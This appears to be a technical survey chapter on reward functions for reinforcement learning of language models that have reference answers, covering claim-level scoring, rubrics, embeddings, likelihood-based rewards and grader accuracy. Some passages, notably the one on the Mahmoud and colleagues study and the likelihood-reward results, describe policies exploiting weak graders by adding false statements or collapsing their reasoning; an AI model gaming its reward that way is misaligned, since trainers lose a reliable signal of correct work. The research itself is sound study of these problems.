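
A rating from 1 to 10 can separate B from a worthless answer, but the grader has to decide by itself how many points to deduct for a contradiction. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference helps such a rating. They trained policies on medical questions and tested them on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The policy trained on ratings made without a reference scored 23.9%, and the one trained on ratings that compared each response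 with a reference scored 31.7%. A model fine-tuned directly on the expert answers scored 20.4%.

The alternative is to split the verdict into parts, judge each part and average the results. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) analyse when this brings the training update closer to the one a perfect pass-or-fail grader would produce. Averaging $K$ verdicts with independent errors reduces the noise, since the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$. But it also gives partial credit to answers that should fail.

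The three-claim reference shows how these effects trade off. If a grader judges each claim correctly 95% of the time, whether the claim is present or not, answer B earns an average reward of (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05)/3 = 0.65, although under strict grading it should earn 0. The expected squared error is $0.65^2$ plus a variance of 0.016, or about 0.44. With a single yes-or-no verdict on B, the expected squared error equals the probability of wrongly accepting it, so splitting the verdict by claim helps only if that probability is above about 44%. The threshold is about 2% for wrongly accepting an answer with all three claims wrong, and also about 2% for wrongly rejecting A. Splitting therefore makes the reward more reliable for clearly right and clearly wrong answers but often less reliable for nearly right ones, at least if the trainer wants nearly right answers to fail. Grading errors that tend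 to occur together reduce the benefit.

Splitting the judgment into separate criteria has helped in experiments without reference answers. Dash and colleagues had a language model convert each instruction into a checklist and raised scores by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether responses follow instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of two attempts at a computer task had succeeded. The model was right 75.2% to 76.4% of the time with any one criterion and 78.3% with three combined.

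### Separate claims

Claim-level scoring splits both texts into short factual statements and checks entailment for each. Let $R$ be the set of claims in the reference and $O$ the set of claims in the answer. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer entails, and precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference entails:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\{r \in R : y \models r\}|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\{o \in O : a \models o\}|}{|O|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

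Answer A has a recall of 3/3 and a precision of 3/3, so its $F_1$ is 1. B has 2/3 for both, which gives 0.67. C has the same recall as A, so recall alone would score them equally, but C's precision is 3/4, which lowers its $F_1$ to 0.86.

Precision against the reference does not distinguish false additions from true ones. If C had added, correctly, that consumer law may penalise a shop for misleading prices, its precision would still be 3/4, because the reference doesn't mention consumer law. A trainer can avoid this by checking the answer's claims against a fuller source. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further. It defines ideal precision as the share of an answer's claims that are true, and measures ideal recall against all the correct facts a good answer should contain. Nobody has a complete list of those facts, so the paper's actual reward is an approximation.

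*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses $F_1$ as the only reward to train an 8B Llama model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o extracts the reference claims from each conversation once, and these are stored. During training, the model writes three notes for each conversation, and GPT-4o extracts each note's claims and checks entailment between them and the reference claims in both directions. The conversation replaces a written reference and contains everything the note may legitimately include, so the reward rarely penalizes a true claim for being absent from the reference.

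Training raised $F_1$ from 0.732 to 0.782 on held-out conversations and from 0.753 to 0.788 on a collection the policy had not trained on. On the held-out conversations, precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899 and recall from 0.646 to 0.692. The same tool computed these scores and the reward. When GPT-5 compared notes from before and after training, it picked the later notes more often for completeness and brevity. For factuality, it picked each almost equally often, although it counted fewer invented statements in the later notes. The gain in completeness is therefore better supported than the gain in accuracy.

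Precision on its own encourages short answers. "The shop does not have to sell at the marked price" has a precision of 1 and leaves out two of the three points. With no reference claims to measure recall, trainers need another term that rewards content. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(y \text{ beats a baseline response})$$

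where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ the number that retrieved evidence supports. The logarithm rewards detail, with diminishing returns, and a language model decides whether the answer is better than the baseline response. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the same reason for the additional terms. A stricter design, in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives 1 only if the reference material supports every claim and subtracts a penalty for thin answers. It would reject both B and C, without distinguishing a single false sentence from ten.

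Recall can also be measured without extracting claims from the answer. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) prepares questions with known answers, has a model answer them from the policy's text, and rewards the policy for the share answered correctly. In the contract case, one question could be who makes the offer. A model reading B would wrongly reply that the shop does.

Claim counts depend on how the extractor divides the text. If C restated each of its three correct points and the extractor counted the restatements separately, C's precision would rise from 3/4 to 6/7, although the false sentence would still be there. Splitting can also lose the connection between claims. "The tag is an invitation to treat because it carries the wrong price" gives the wrong reason, since a tag with the right price would also be an invitation to treat. Splitting the sentence at "because" leaves two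 true claims and removes the mistake.

### Rubrics written from the reference

A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, each with a weight. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question from its reference answer. Each criterion should be checkable on its own, without specialist knowledge. The models labelled the criteria Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Pitfall criteria describe mistakes to avoid and use positive wording, such as "the response avoids misinformation". During training, a grader decides for each criterion $j$ whether the response meets it, so that $c_j$ is 1 or 0, and the reward is

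$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For the contract question, suppose the rubric marks the first two claims as Essential and the claim about the customer as Important, and includes the Pitfall criterion "does not call the tag an offer". The weights sum to 3.6. A and C meet every criterion and score 1. B fails the criterion about the customer and scores 2.9/3.6 = 0.81. The false sentence in C does not lower its score because no criterion covers it.

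A broader Pitfall criterion, "makes no false statement of law", would lower C's score to 2.7/3.6 = 0.75 and B's to 2/3.6 = 0.56. But the grader would then need to know contract law, and a rubric was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The most successful version gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up weights. It scored 35.9% on the HealthBench prompts, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics, 32.0% for rubrics a model wrote without seeing the reference, and 31.7% for ratings against the reference itself. Rubrics are therefore most useful here when they carry information from a reference. The advantage over ratings against the reference was smaller in the main experiments. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

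GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench responses, so its errors may have inflated the results. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, rubrics still improved accuracy by up to a relative 7% over ratings without a reference.

Rubrics can also cover reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps* recommends using them to guard against solutions that reach the right number without a valid derivation. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics can penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that would pass a check of the final answer.

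Later work from the same company, Scale AI, gives more reason for caution. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited the response in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria and 19.8% on science criteria. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%.

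They also examined 53,447 cases in which a training grader marked a criterion as met but the whole panel disagreed. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 34.6%, the grader inferred something that the response did not state. In the remaining 29.4%, the response was on the right topic but made a different claim. The shares were almost the same for a weak grader and a strong one. A criterion such as "states that the shop may refuse because the tag is an invitation to treat" is safer split into two, one for the right to refuse and one for the invitation to treat, although the causal link between them may then need a third.

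Even a good grader cannot correct for what a rubric leaves out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarizes a result in which, with the stronger grader, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The latter's ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 points, but those for factual correctness fell by 0.85 and those for conciseness by 2.91. Criteria that reward the presence of some content carried 90.2% of the weight. The formula used by Mahmoud and colleagues allows negative weights for undesirable content, but their datasets contained none. A rubric that only rewards the presence of content gives C full marks, and a policy can gain by adding statements even if some are false.

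One response is to improve the rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves randomly chosen criteria out of the reward at each training step.

### Embeddings and word overlap

An encoder is a model that converts a text into a vector, called an embedding. Texts about similar things usually get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used this as a reward for explanations of answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. Their encoder has 600 million parameters and processes each text in a single pass, so it is much cheaper than a grader that generates text. Because the explanations all had fairly similar vectors, they subtracted each response's similarity to an average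 explanation:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\,\big[\cos(v_{\text{response}}, v_{\text{reference}}) - \cos(v_{\text{response}}, v_{\text{average}})\big]$$

They compared this reward with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and with scores from a language model. Three other language models then judged pairs of explanations, and these judgments determined each policy's Elo rating, as in chess. The policy trained with the embedding reward was rated 1554, compared with 1507 for ROUGE-L, 1481 for the language model's scores, and 1467 for the baseline. On the usual Elo scale, the embedding policy would win about 57% of comparisons with the ROUGE-L policy and 60% with the policy trained on the language model's scores.

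Accuracy on the questions was almost identical for the three rewards, at 58.1%, 58.0% and 58.0%. Every version also included a separate reward for the exact multiple-choice answer, so the similarity reward was needed only for the explanation. The experiment does not show that embeddings alone can judge whether a long answer is correct. B would be difficult for them because it differs from the reference only by swapping "shop" and "customer" in one sentence. Most encoders would probably place it very close to the reference, perhaps closer than A.

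Word overlap fails on these answers, as Jaccard similarity did on the shorter ones. Token $F_1$, the standard overlap measure in question answering, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Counting each distinct word once, A shares three words with the reference and scores 6/38 = 0.16, C scores 36/44 = 0.82, and B scores 1. In real data, Bulian and colleagues found an overlap of 0.84 between the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP". They also found many equivalent answers at every level of overlap above zero, so a score of 0.6 does not mean an answer is twice as correct as one that scores 0.3.

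In the experiment by Pappone and colleagues, ROUGE-L still improved on the baseline, probably because they used it alongside an exact check of the answer. The Jaccard reward of Su and colleagues had no such check.

If the three answers formed one GRPO group, the scores would lead to these advantages:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, equivalence required | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
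| One verdict, additions allowed | +0.71 | −1.41 | +0.71 |
| Claim recall | +0.71 | −1.41 | +0.71 |
| Claim $F_1$ | +1.16 | −1.28 | +0.12 |
| Rubric with the narrow Pitfall criterion | +0.71 | −1.41 | +0.71 |
| Rubric with the broad Pitfall criterion | +1.27 | −1.17 | −0.10 |
| Word overlap | −1.38 | +0.94 | +0.44 |

Claim $F_1$ ranks the answers sensibly, but the update still makes C slightly more likely because C's score is just above the group's average. In a group of better answers, C would get a negative advantage. Using word overlap as the reward makes the only fully correct answer less likely.

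### Proofs

All these methods assume that a correct answer makes roughly the same claims as the reference, but a correct proof may not. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root. The reference solution depends on a lemma about polynomials with two consecutive zero coefficients, which it proves in two ways, by Rolle's theorem and by Descartes' rule of signs. Both proofs of the lemma are complete but have few statements in common, so measuring claim recall against one would penalise the other. The grader has to judge whether the proof is valid, and can use the reference only as a guide to what needs proving and where the difficulty lies.

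Graders sometimes penalize a valid answer for differing from the reference. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a language model with access to the instructor's solution sometimes gave lower marks to students who had taken a different approach. Human teaching assistants agreed with each other on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, but with the model only 63% to 67% of the time. To prevent this, the grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) puts mathematical validity above the marking scheme. The grader must match the steps of another method to equivalent items in the scheme, and may not deduct marks merely because a listed step is missing.

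Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured what a grader gains from the reference. Experts marked 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems from 0 to 7. Six language models then marked the proofs with the reference solution, with a marking scheme that another model had written from it, with both, or with neither. The table gives the average distance from the experts' marks, in points:

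| Grader | Reference and scheme | Scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

The marking scheme accounts for most of the improvement. The reference alone barely helps DeepSeek-R1, and adding it to the scheme makes five of the six graders slightly worse. A marking scheme is in effect a rubric that specifies which steps matter, whereas a grader with only the reference has to work this out. But part of the advantage may come from the experts using the same scheme. When Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its marks moved further from the experts'.

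Without a reference or marking scheme, graders are too generous, especially towards bad proofs. For proofs that the experts marked 0 to 2, o3 gave on average 1.7 points more without these aids than with them. In training, this would reward proofs that look convincing but make little progress.

How freely a grader should credit solutions that differ from the marking scheme depends on its ability. o3 was off by 0.96 points when told to accept valid alternatives and by 1.10 when told to follow the scheme literally. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the literal instructions, at 1.23 points against 1.34. Weaker graders tend to give credit too easily when they have more freedom.

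A newer test gives less favourable results. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into reference solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025 and obtained 48 proofs with expert marks. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in marks more heavily. All 14 models scored below 0.70 when given the reference and marking scheme, and the highest score without either was 0.53. Two human experts reached 0.76.

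The reference and scheme raised agreement by only 0.06 on average, and some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without them. These models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content. The test may also overstate how well graders do with the reference, because every proof in it is an altered copy of the reference solution and a line-by-line comparison can reveal the error. It does not measure whether a grader recognises a valid proof that takes a different approach.

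More computation can help. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate the arguments, focusing on the marks that looked most plausible or had few ratings. This raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63. The procedure requires a reference and a marking scheme.

Much higher figures have been reported for average marks. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with human averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Errors on individual proofs partly cancel in an average, and the paper recommends human checks where individual marks matter. Reinforcement learning depends on marks for individual proofs, and on these Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement of 0.26 to 0.55, using the same grading prompt with other models.

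A grader used for training also needs to rank several attempts at the same problem correctly. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues tested this by having graders choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave an average of 2.48 points out of 7 to the proofs chosen by a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. The average rose to 4.14 when proofs were chosen by the median of five marks from o3, which was given the reference and marking scheme each time. Always choosing the best proof would have given an average of 4.62.

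## Using the probability of the reference answer as the reward

A trainer who has a reference answer can also compute a reward without a grader. The policy reasons about the problem, the trainer appends the reference to that reasoning, and the policy computes the reference's probability. Reasoning that makes the reference more probable gets a higher reward. The policy's own final answer doesn't affect the reward, so no grader has to judge whether it means the same thing as the reference. This method still requires a known answer, unlike rewards based on the policy's confidence in its own output.

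### VeriFree's objective

VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derives this reward from ordinary exact matching. Split a response into the reasoning $z$ and the final answer $b$, and suppose that only one string, the reference $a$, counts as correct. The expected reward on a problem $x$ is then

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbb{1}(b=a)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_b \pi_\theta(b\mid x,z)\,\mathbb{1}(b=a)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\big]$$

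The indicator is zero for every string except $a$, so only one term of the sum remains. For a given piece of reasoning, the average exact-match reward over all the answers the policy might write equals the probability of the reference. The trainer can therefore compute that average directly instead of sampling an answer and checking it. This takes one pass over the reference, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

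$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z) = \prod_{t=1}^{|a|} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x,z,a_{<t})$$

One question in VeriFree's training data asks which hazard class has a black-and-white label with a skull and crossbones, and the reference answer is "Class 6". Suppose the model writes in one reasoning trace only that the label warns of danger, and then gives the reference a probability of 0.2. In another trace, it identifies the label as the one for toxic substances, and the probability rises to 0.6. VeriFree uses these probabilities as the rewards for the two traces.

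With sampled answers and exact matching, each reward is 0 or 1. Both traces get the same reward 44% of the time, and the policy then learns nothing from comparing them. The better trace gets the higher reward 48% of the time, and the worse one does 8% of the time. The average difference is still 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.4, but any single comparison may show no difference or favor the worse trace.

If the policy produces the two traces equally often, the exact-match reward has a variance of 0.24. Of this, 0.04 comes from the difference between the traces and 0.20 from sampling the answer. VeriFree removes the second part. The same argument applies to the gradient estimate, whose variance is never larger than with sampled answers. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the guarantee assumes a unique answer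 string and exact matching.

### The two terms of the gradient

Both the reasoning and the probability of the reference depend on the policy's parameters, so differentiating $J$ gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z\mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term makes the reasoning more likely, in proportion to its reward. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, weighted by the same reward. In practice, VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from the weight of the first term only. For the two traces above, the reasoning then gets weights of −0.4 and +0.4, and the reference answer keeps weights of 0.2 and 0.6. Without the subtraction, a 1.7B model ended more than three points lower on MMLU-Pro.

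The weight on the second term matters when the reasoning is wrong. Suppose a trace concludes that 7 apples are left and the reference is 6. JEPO, an earlier method based on log-probabilities, gives the second term a weight of 1 after every trace, so it trains the policy to write "6" after an argument for 7. VeriFree gives this update little weight because "6" is improbable after that trace.

When the reference is joined to the reasoning, the tokenizer may divide the characters at the join differently from how the policy generated them. The update then applies to a token sequence that the policy would not have produced. VeriFree cuts the reasoning one character before the end of the tag that introduces the answer, where the division is always the same. Training was less stable with a plain text split.

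### Many wordings and long references

The derivation fails when more than one wording is correct. A perfect grader's expected reward is the total probability of all correct wordings, whereas VeriFree counts only the reference's wording. On the contract question, suppose one trace leads to a correct answer 90% of the time but to the reference's exact words only once in a thousand. Another leads to a correct answer half the time, but it uses phrases from the reference, such as "marked price" and "invitation to treat", and leads to the exact words once in a hundred. The second trace earns ten times the reward of the first. Training on this reward therefore teaches the reference's style as well as its content, and style may affect the reward more than content does.

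The loss seems to be small for short mathematical answers. In a VeriFree experiment, a 1.7B model trained with equivalent forms of each answer in a mathematics dataset scored only slightly higher than one trained without them. Sentences have far more equivalent forms than numbers do, so this result probably doesn't apply to prose.

Long references cause a separate problem because their probabilities are very small. The two-sentence reference for the contract question has about 24 tokens, counting punctuation. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole reference has a probability of about 0.08, and a 100-token reference would have a probability of about 0.00003. With rewards this small, the update almost vanishes. GRPO's normalisation restores the update's size but also magnifies differences that come from a single unexpected word. VeriFree's main experiments avoided the problem by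 keeping only references of fewer than seven tokens.

### Averages, baselines and logarithms

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the product of the token probabilities with their mean. In one of the paper's examples, two traces give a three-token reference the probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference that comes entirely from the first token and may only reflect a choice of synonym. The means are 0.54 and 0.55.

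This robustness also makes the mean less sensitive to a single decisive word. In the contract reference, the word "not" decides the first point. If a trace wrongly concludes that the shop must sell, the probability of "not" might fall from 0.95 to 0.05. The product becomes 19 times smaller, but the mean falls by less than 0.04. Most of the other tokens stay probable whatever the reasoning, because the policy sees the preceding words of the reference when it predicts each one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Direct Reasoning Optimization, which gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities vary most between rollouts. "Not" would then count for more than "price", although a token's probability can also vary because of style.

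RLPR also subtracts a baseline, the same score computed without any reasoning, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat r = \operatorname{clip}\Big(\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \pi_\theta(a_t\mid x,z,a_{<t}) \;-\; \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \pi_\theta(a_t\mid x,a_{<t}),\;0,\;1\Big)$$

The reward is now small when the policy could guess the reference from the question alone. However, the baseline is the same for every rollout on a problem, so it cancels out if the algorithm also subtracts the group's mean. The baseline then affects the update only through clipping, which sets the reward to 0 when the reasoning makes the reference less probable. RLPR also drops problems whose rewards barely vary between rollouts, using a threshold that follows the recent average of this variation.

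Yu and colleagues removed or replaced these parts one at a time on a 7B model. The full method scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems. Removing either the baseline or the filter lowered the score by a little under three points. Replacing the mean with the likelihood of the whole sequence lowered it to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%.

Taking the logarithm is another way to handle small products, since it turns them into sums. A rise from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-38}$ is negligible as a probability but adds 4.6 to the log-probability. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses a log-probability reward because binary verdicts carry little information. NOVER, another method in the survey, ranks the rollouts in each group by the perplexity of the reference. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so a lower value means the text is more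 probable.

### A reward for the answer the policy wrote

None of these changes gives credit for a correct paraphrase as such. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, return to scoring the policy's own answer $b$, but without a grader. They ask how probable the reference is after the kind of reasoning that leads to $b$. With $M$ sampled traces $z_1,\dots,z_M$, the reward is

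$$R(b,a) = \frac{\sum_{j} \pi_\theta(b\mid x,z_j)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)}{\sum_{j} \pi_\theta(b\mid x,z_j)}$$

This is an average of the reference's probability, weighted by the probability of the answer $b$ after each trace. Suppose two traces give the reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. An answer with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 after those traces gets a reward of (0.02 + 0.18)/0.4 = 0.5, while one with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.3. A paraphrase of the reference usually follows from the same reasoning, so it scores well. In one example, the question was whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference was "No". Sixteen sampled answers took ten different forms, and all the correct ones received some reward.

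Wrong answers can also follow from similar reasoning. For a counting problem whose answer is 14, the answer 14 scored 0.752, 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored almost nothing. The answer 13 is wrong, although Xiao and colleagues consider its score reasonable because it is close to 14. It gets credit because traces that support 14 also make 13 fairly probable.

### Long answers

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested several of these rewards on theorem proofs and general instructions with long reference answers. For a 3B Llama model on the proofs, the results were:

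| Training | Perplexity of the reference | Length of reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning without reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The model learned nothing from the plain probability, probably because the product of the token probabilities was so small. The other two rewards only matched supervised fine-tuning, and did so by eliminating the reasoning. The lengths include formatting tokens, so almost no reasoning was left. Before training, the reference answer already tended to be more probable after shorter reasoning, which may have started the decline in length. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. JEPO eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers, but its training was about ten times as long.

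These experiments measure only how probable the reference became. They don't show whether the models' own proofs were valid, and they include no policy trained with a grader.

On short mathematical answers, the same Llama model solved 43% to 44% of the MATH test problems when it always took the most probable token, whether it was trained with one of these rewards or with exact matching. When it sampled its answers, it solved 35% after training with log-probability and 41% after training with either plain probability or exact matching. The logarithm heavily penalises giving the correct answer a very low probability, which encourages the model to spread probability over all the plausible answers.

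### Comparisons with graders

The direct comparisons all use the 1.5B grader of Ma and colleagues, and nearly all the tests are multiple-choice or mathematical (accuracy in per cent):

| Source | Policy | Tests | Grader | VeriFree | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* | Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 63.0 | 63.5 | |
| | Qwen3-4B | SuperGPQA | 34.3 | 35.1 | |
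| | Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 65.9 | 67.2 | |
| | Qwen3-8B | SuperGPQA | 37.1 | 38.0 | |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of seven | 52.0 | 49.4 | 53.6 (RLPR) |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Average of six | 47.7 | 44.9 | 48.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B | Average of six | 51.8 | 48.4 | 52.3 |

Each source reports the best score for the method it proposes. VeriFree scored slightly higher than the grader in its developers' experiments, but about three points lower when two other teams ran it. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, it even did worse than exact matching (46.5% on the 4B model), although it is supposed to give the same expected reward with less noise.

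Longer references could explain part of this, since Xiao and colleagues chose their questions by subject and difficulty. But VeriFree's developers also trained a 4B model on data with longer references, and it still scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 62.8% for the model Ma and colleagues trained with their grader. The wording of the prompt may matter more. Yu and colleagues tried three prompt templates on a 3B model, and VeriFree's performance dropped by 8 points with one of them, while RLPR's hardly changed.

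RLPR's lead over the grader is also uncertain, because Yu and colleagues used a policy that the grader's developers had trained instead of training one on their own data. Their comparison with a rule-based checker is better controlled, and in it RLPR led by 1.0 point on Qwen, 3.8 on Llama and 0.7 on Gemma.

They also tested the rewards directly, on responses to 100 questions that people had marked. On the general questions, the grader scored 0.69 for ranking correct responses above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the rule-based checker scored 0.61. The probability reward improved on the grader by at least 20%, even when a model with 0.5 billion parameters computed it. This measure favours continuous scores, because yes-or-no verdicts leave many ties. A larger grader, or one that gave continuous scores, might have closed the gap.

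Dropping the grader saves memory, though only about 3 gigabytes of weights if the grader is a 1.5B model. Whether it saves time is less clear. Xiao and colleagues trained the 4B model on four H100 processors in 57.5 hours with the grader and 58.7 with VeriFree. Their own method took 67.4 hours with 16 traces per answer. With four traces it took 55.6 hours and still averaged 48.0%.

### Choosing between them

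The probability of the reference is a good reward when the answer is a short name or term with one usual form, such as "Class 6". It needs no second model, and it distinguishes between rollouts that a binary check would score alike. For numbers and formulas, a rule-based checker is as simple and accepts more notations. Averaging the two rewards can help a little. Doing so with the reward of Xiao and colleagues raised their 4B model's score from 48.7% to 49.0%.

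For phrases of moderate length, RLPR or the reward of Xiao and colleagues is safer than the plain product, and both have performed about as well as a small grader so far. A grader is better when a correct answer can take many forms or depends on a few decisive words in a long text, as in the contract case. If there is no adequate grader for long answers, supervised fine-tuning on the references reaches the same likelihood as these rewards with less computation.

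## Grader accuracy and the effect of random errors on training

To measure a grader's accuracy, researchers collect model answers to questions with reference answers, ask people to label which ones match the reference, and count how often the grader agrees with the labels. The score depends on which model answers they collect, and its relevance to training depends on the kind of mistakes the grader makes.

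### Benchmarks for graders

For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions on mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 collections and had 22 models answer them. At least two people labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The finished benchmark has 250 questions for each of four types of reference, with one correct and one wrong answer to every question. It contains no proofs or open-ended questions.

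For a harder version, Yan and colleagues had five strong models grade a large pool of answers and selected cases in which two of the models disagreed with the other three. People labelled these too, and 1,000 answers remained after the removal of unsuitable ones. The graders' accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Grader | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All four types | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
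| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 87.6 | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.2 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 70.6 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 43.2 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 83.6 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 45.9 | 32.5 |

The best graders are least accurate on expressions and text. GPT-4o was right 93.3% of the time when a text reference was a specific term, 85.3% when it had to compare meanings, and 78.1% on equations. Graders often reject an equation because the policy has not simplified it, or a list of values because its order differs from the reference, even when the order doesn't matter.

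Math-Verify's 8.6% accuracy on text answers is far below the 50% it would get by rejecting every answer. The benchmark presumably counts an answer as an error when the library cannot parse it, so the low figure does not mean that the library accepts wrong answers.

On the hard version, 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%. The best grader in the table beats that by less than two points, partly because of how the cases were chosen. At least two of the five models used to select them, including Qwen3-32B, had misjudged each one. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, put the drop on hard items at about 20 points for general models and 8 for the best systems.

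The reference makes a large difference to these scores. Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the standard version fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, collected answers from 19 models on 24 benchmarks and used some of them to train graders with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled all the answers twice, and people labelled every answer in the test sets. On seven benchmarks that the training data did not include, the results were:

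| Grader | Mathematics | Short answers | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5B | 91.9 | 97.0 | 95.5 |
| xVerify, 14B | 95.7 | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 97.5 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 94.7 | 97.4 | 95.9 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 87.7 | 52.8 | 55.5 |

A very small model trained for the task comes close to GPT-4o. Reasoning before the verdict did not improve GPT-4o's score on this test set and added only 0.6 points on the other, where it raised the cost by about half. ByteDance saw a much larger gain, but on cases selected for their difficulty.

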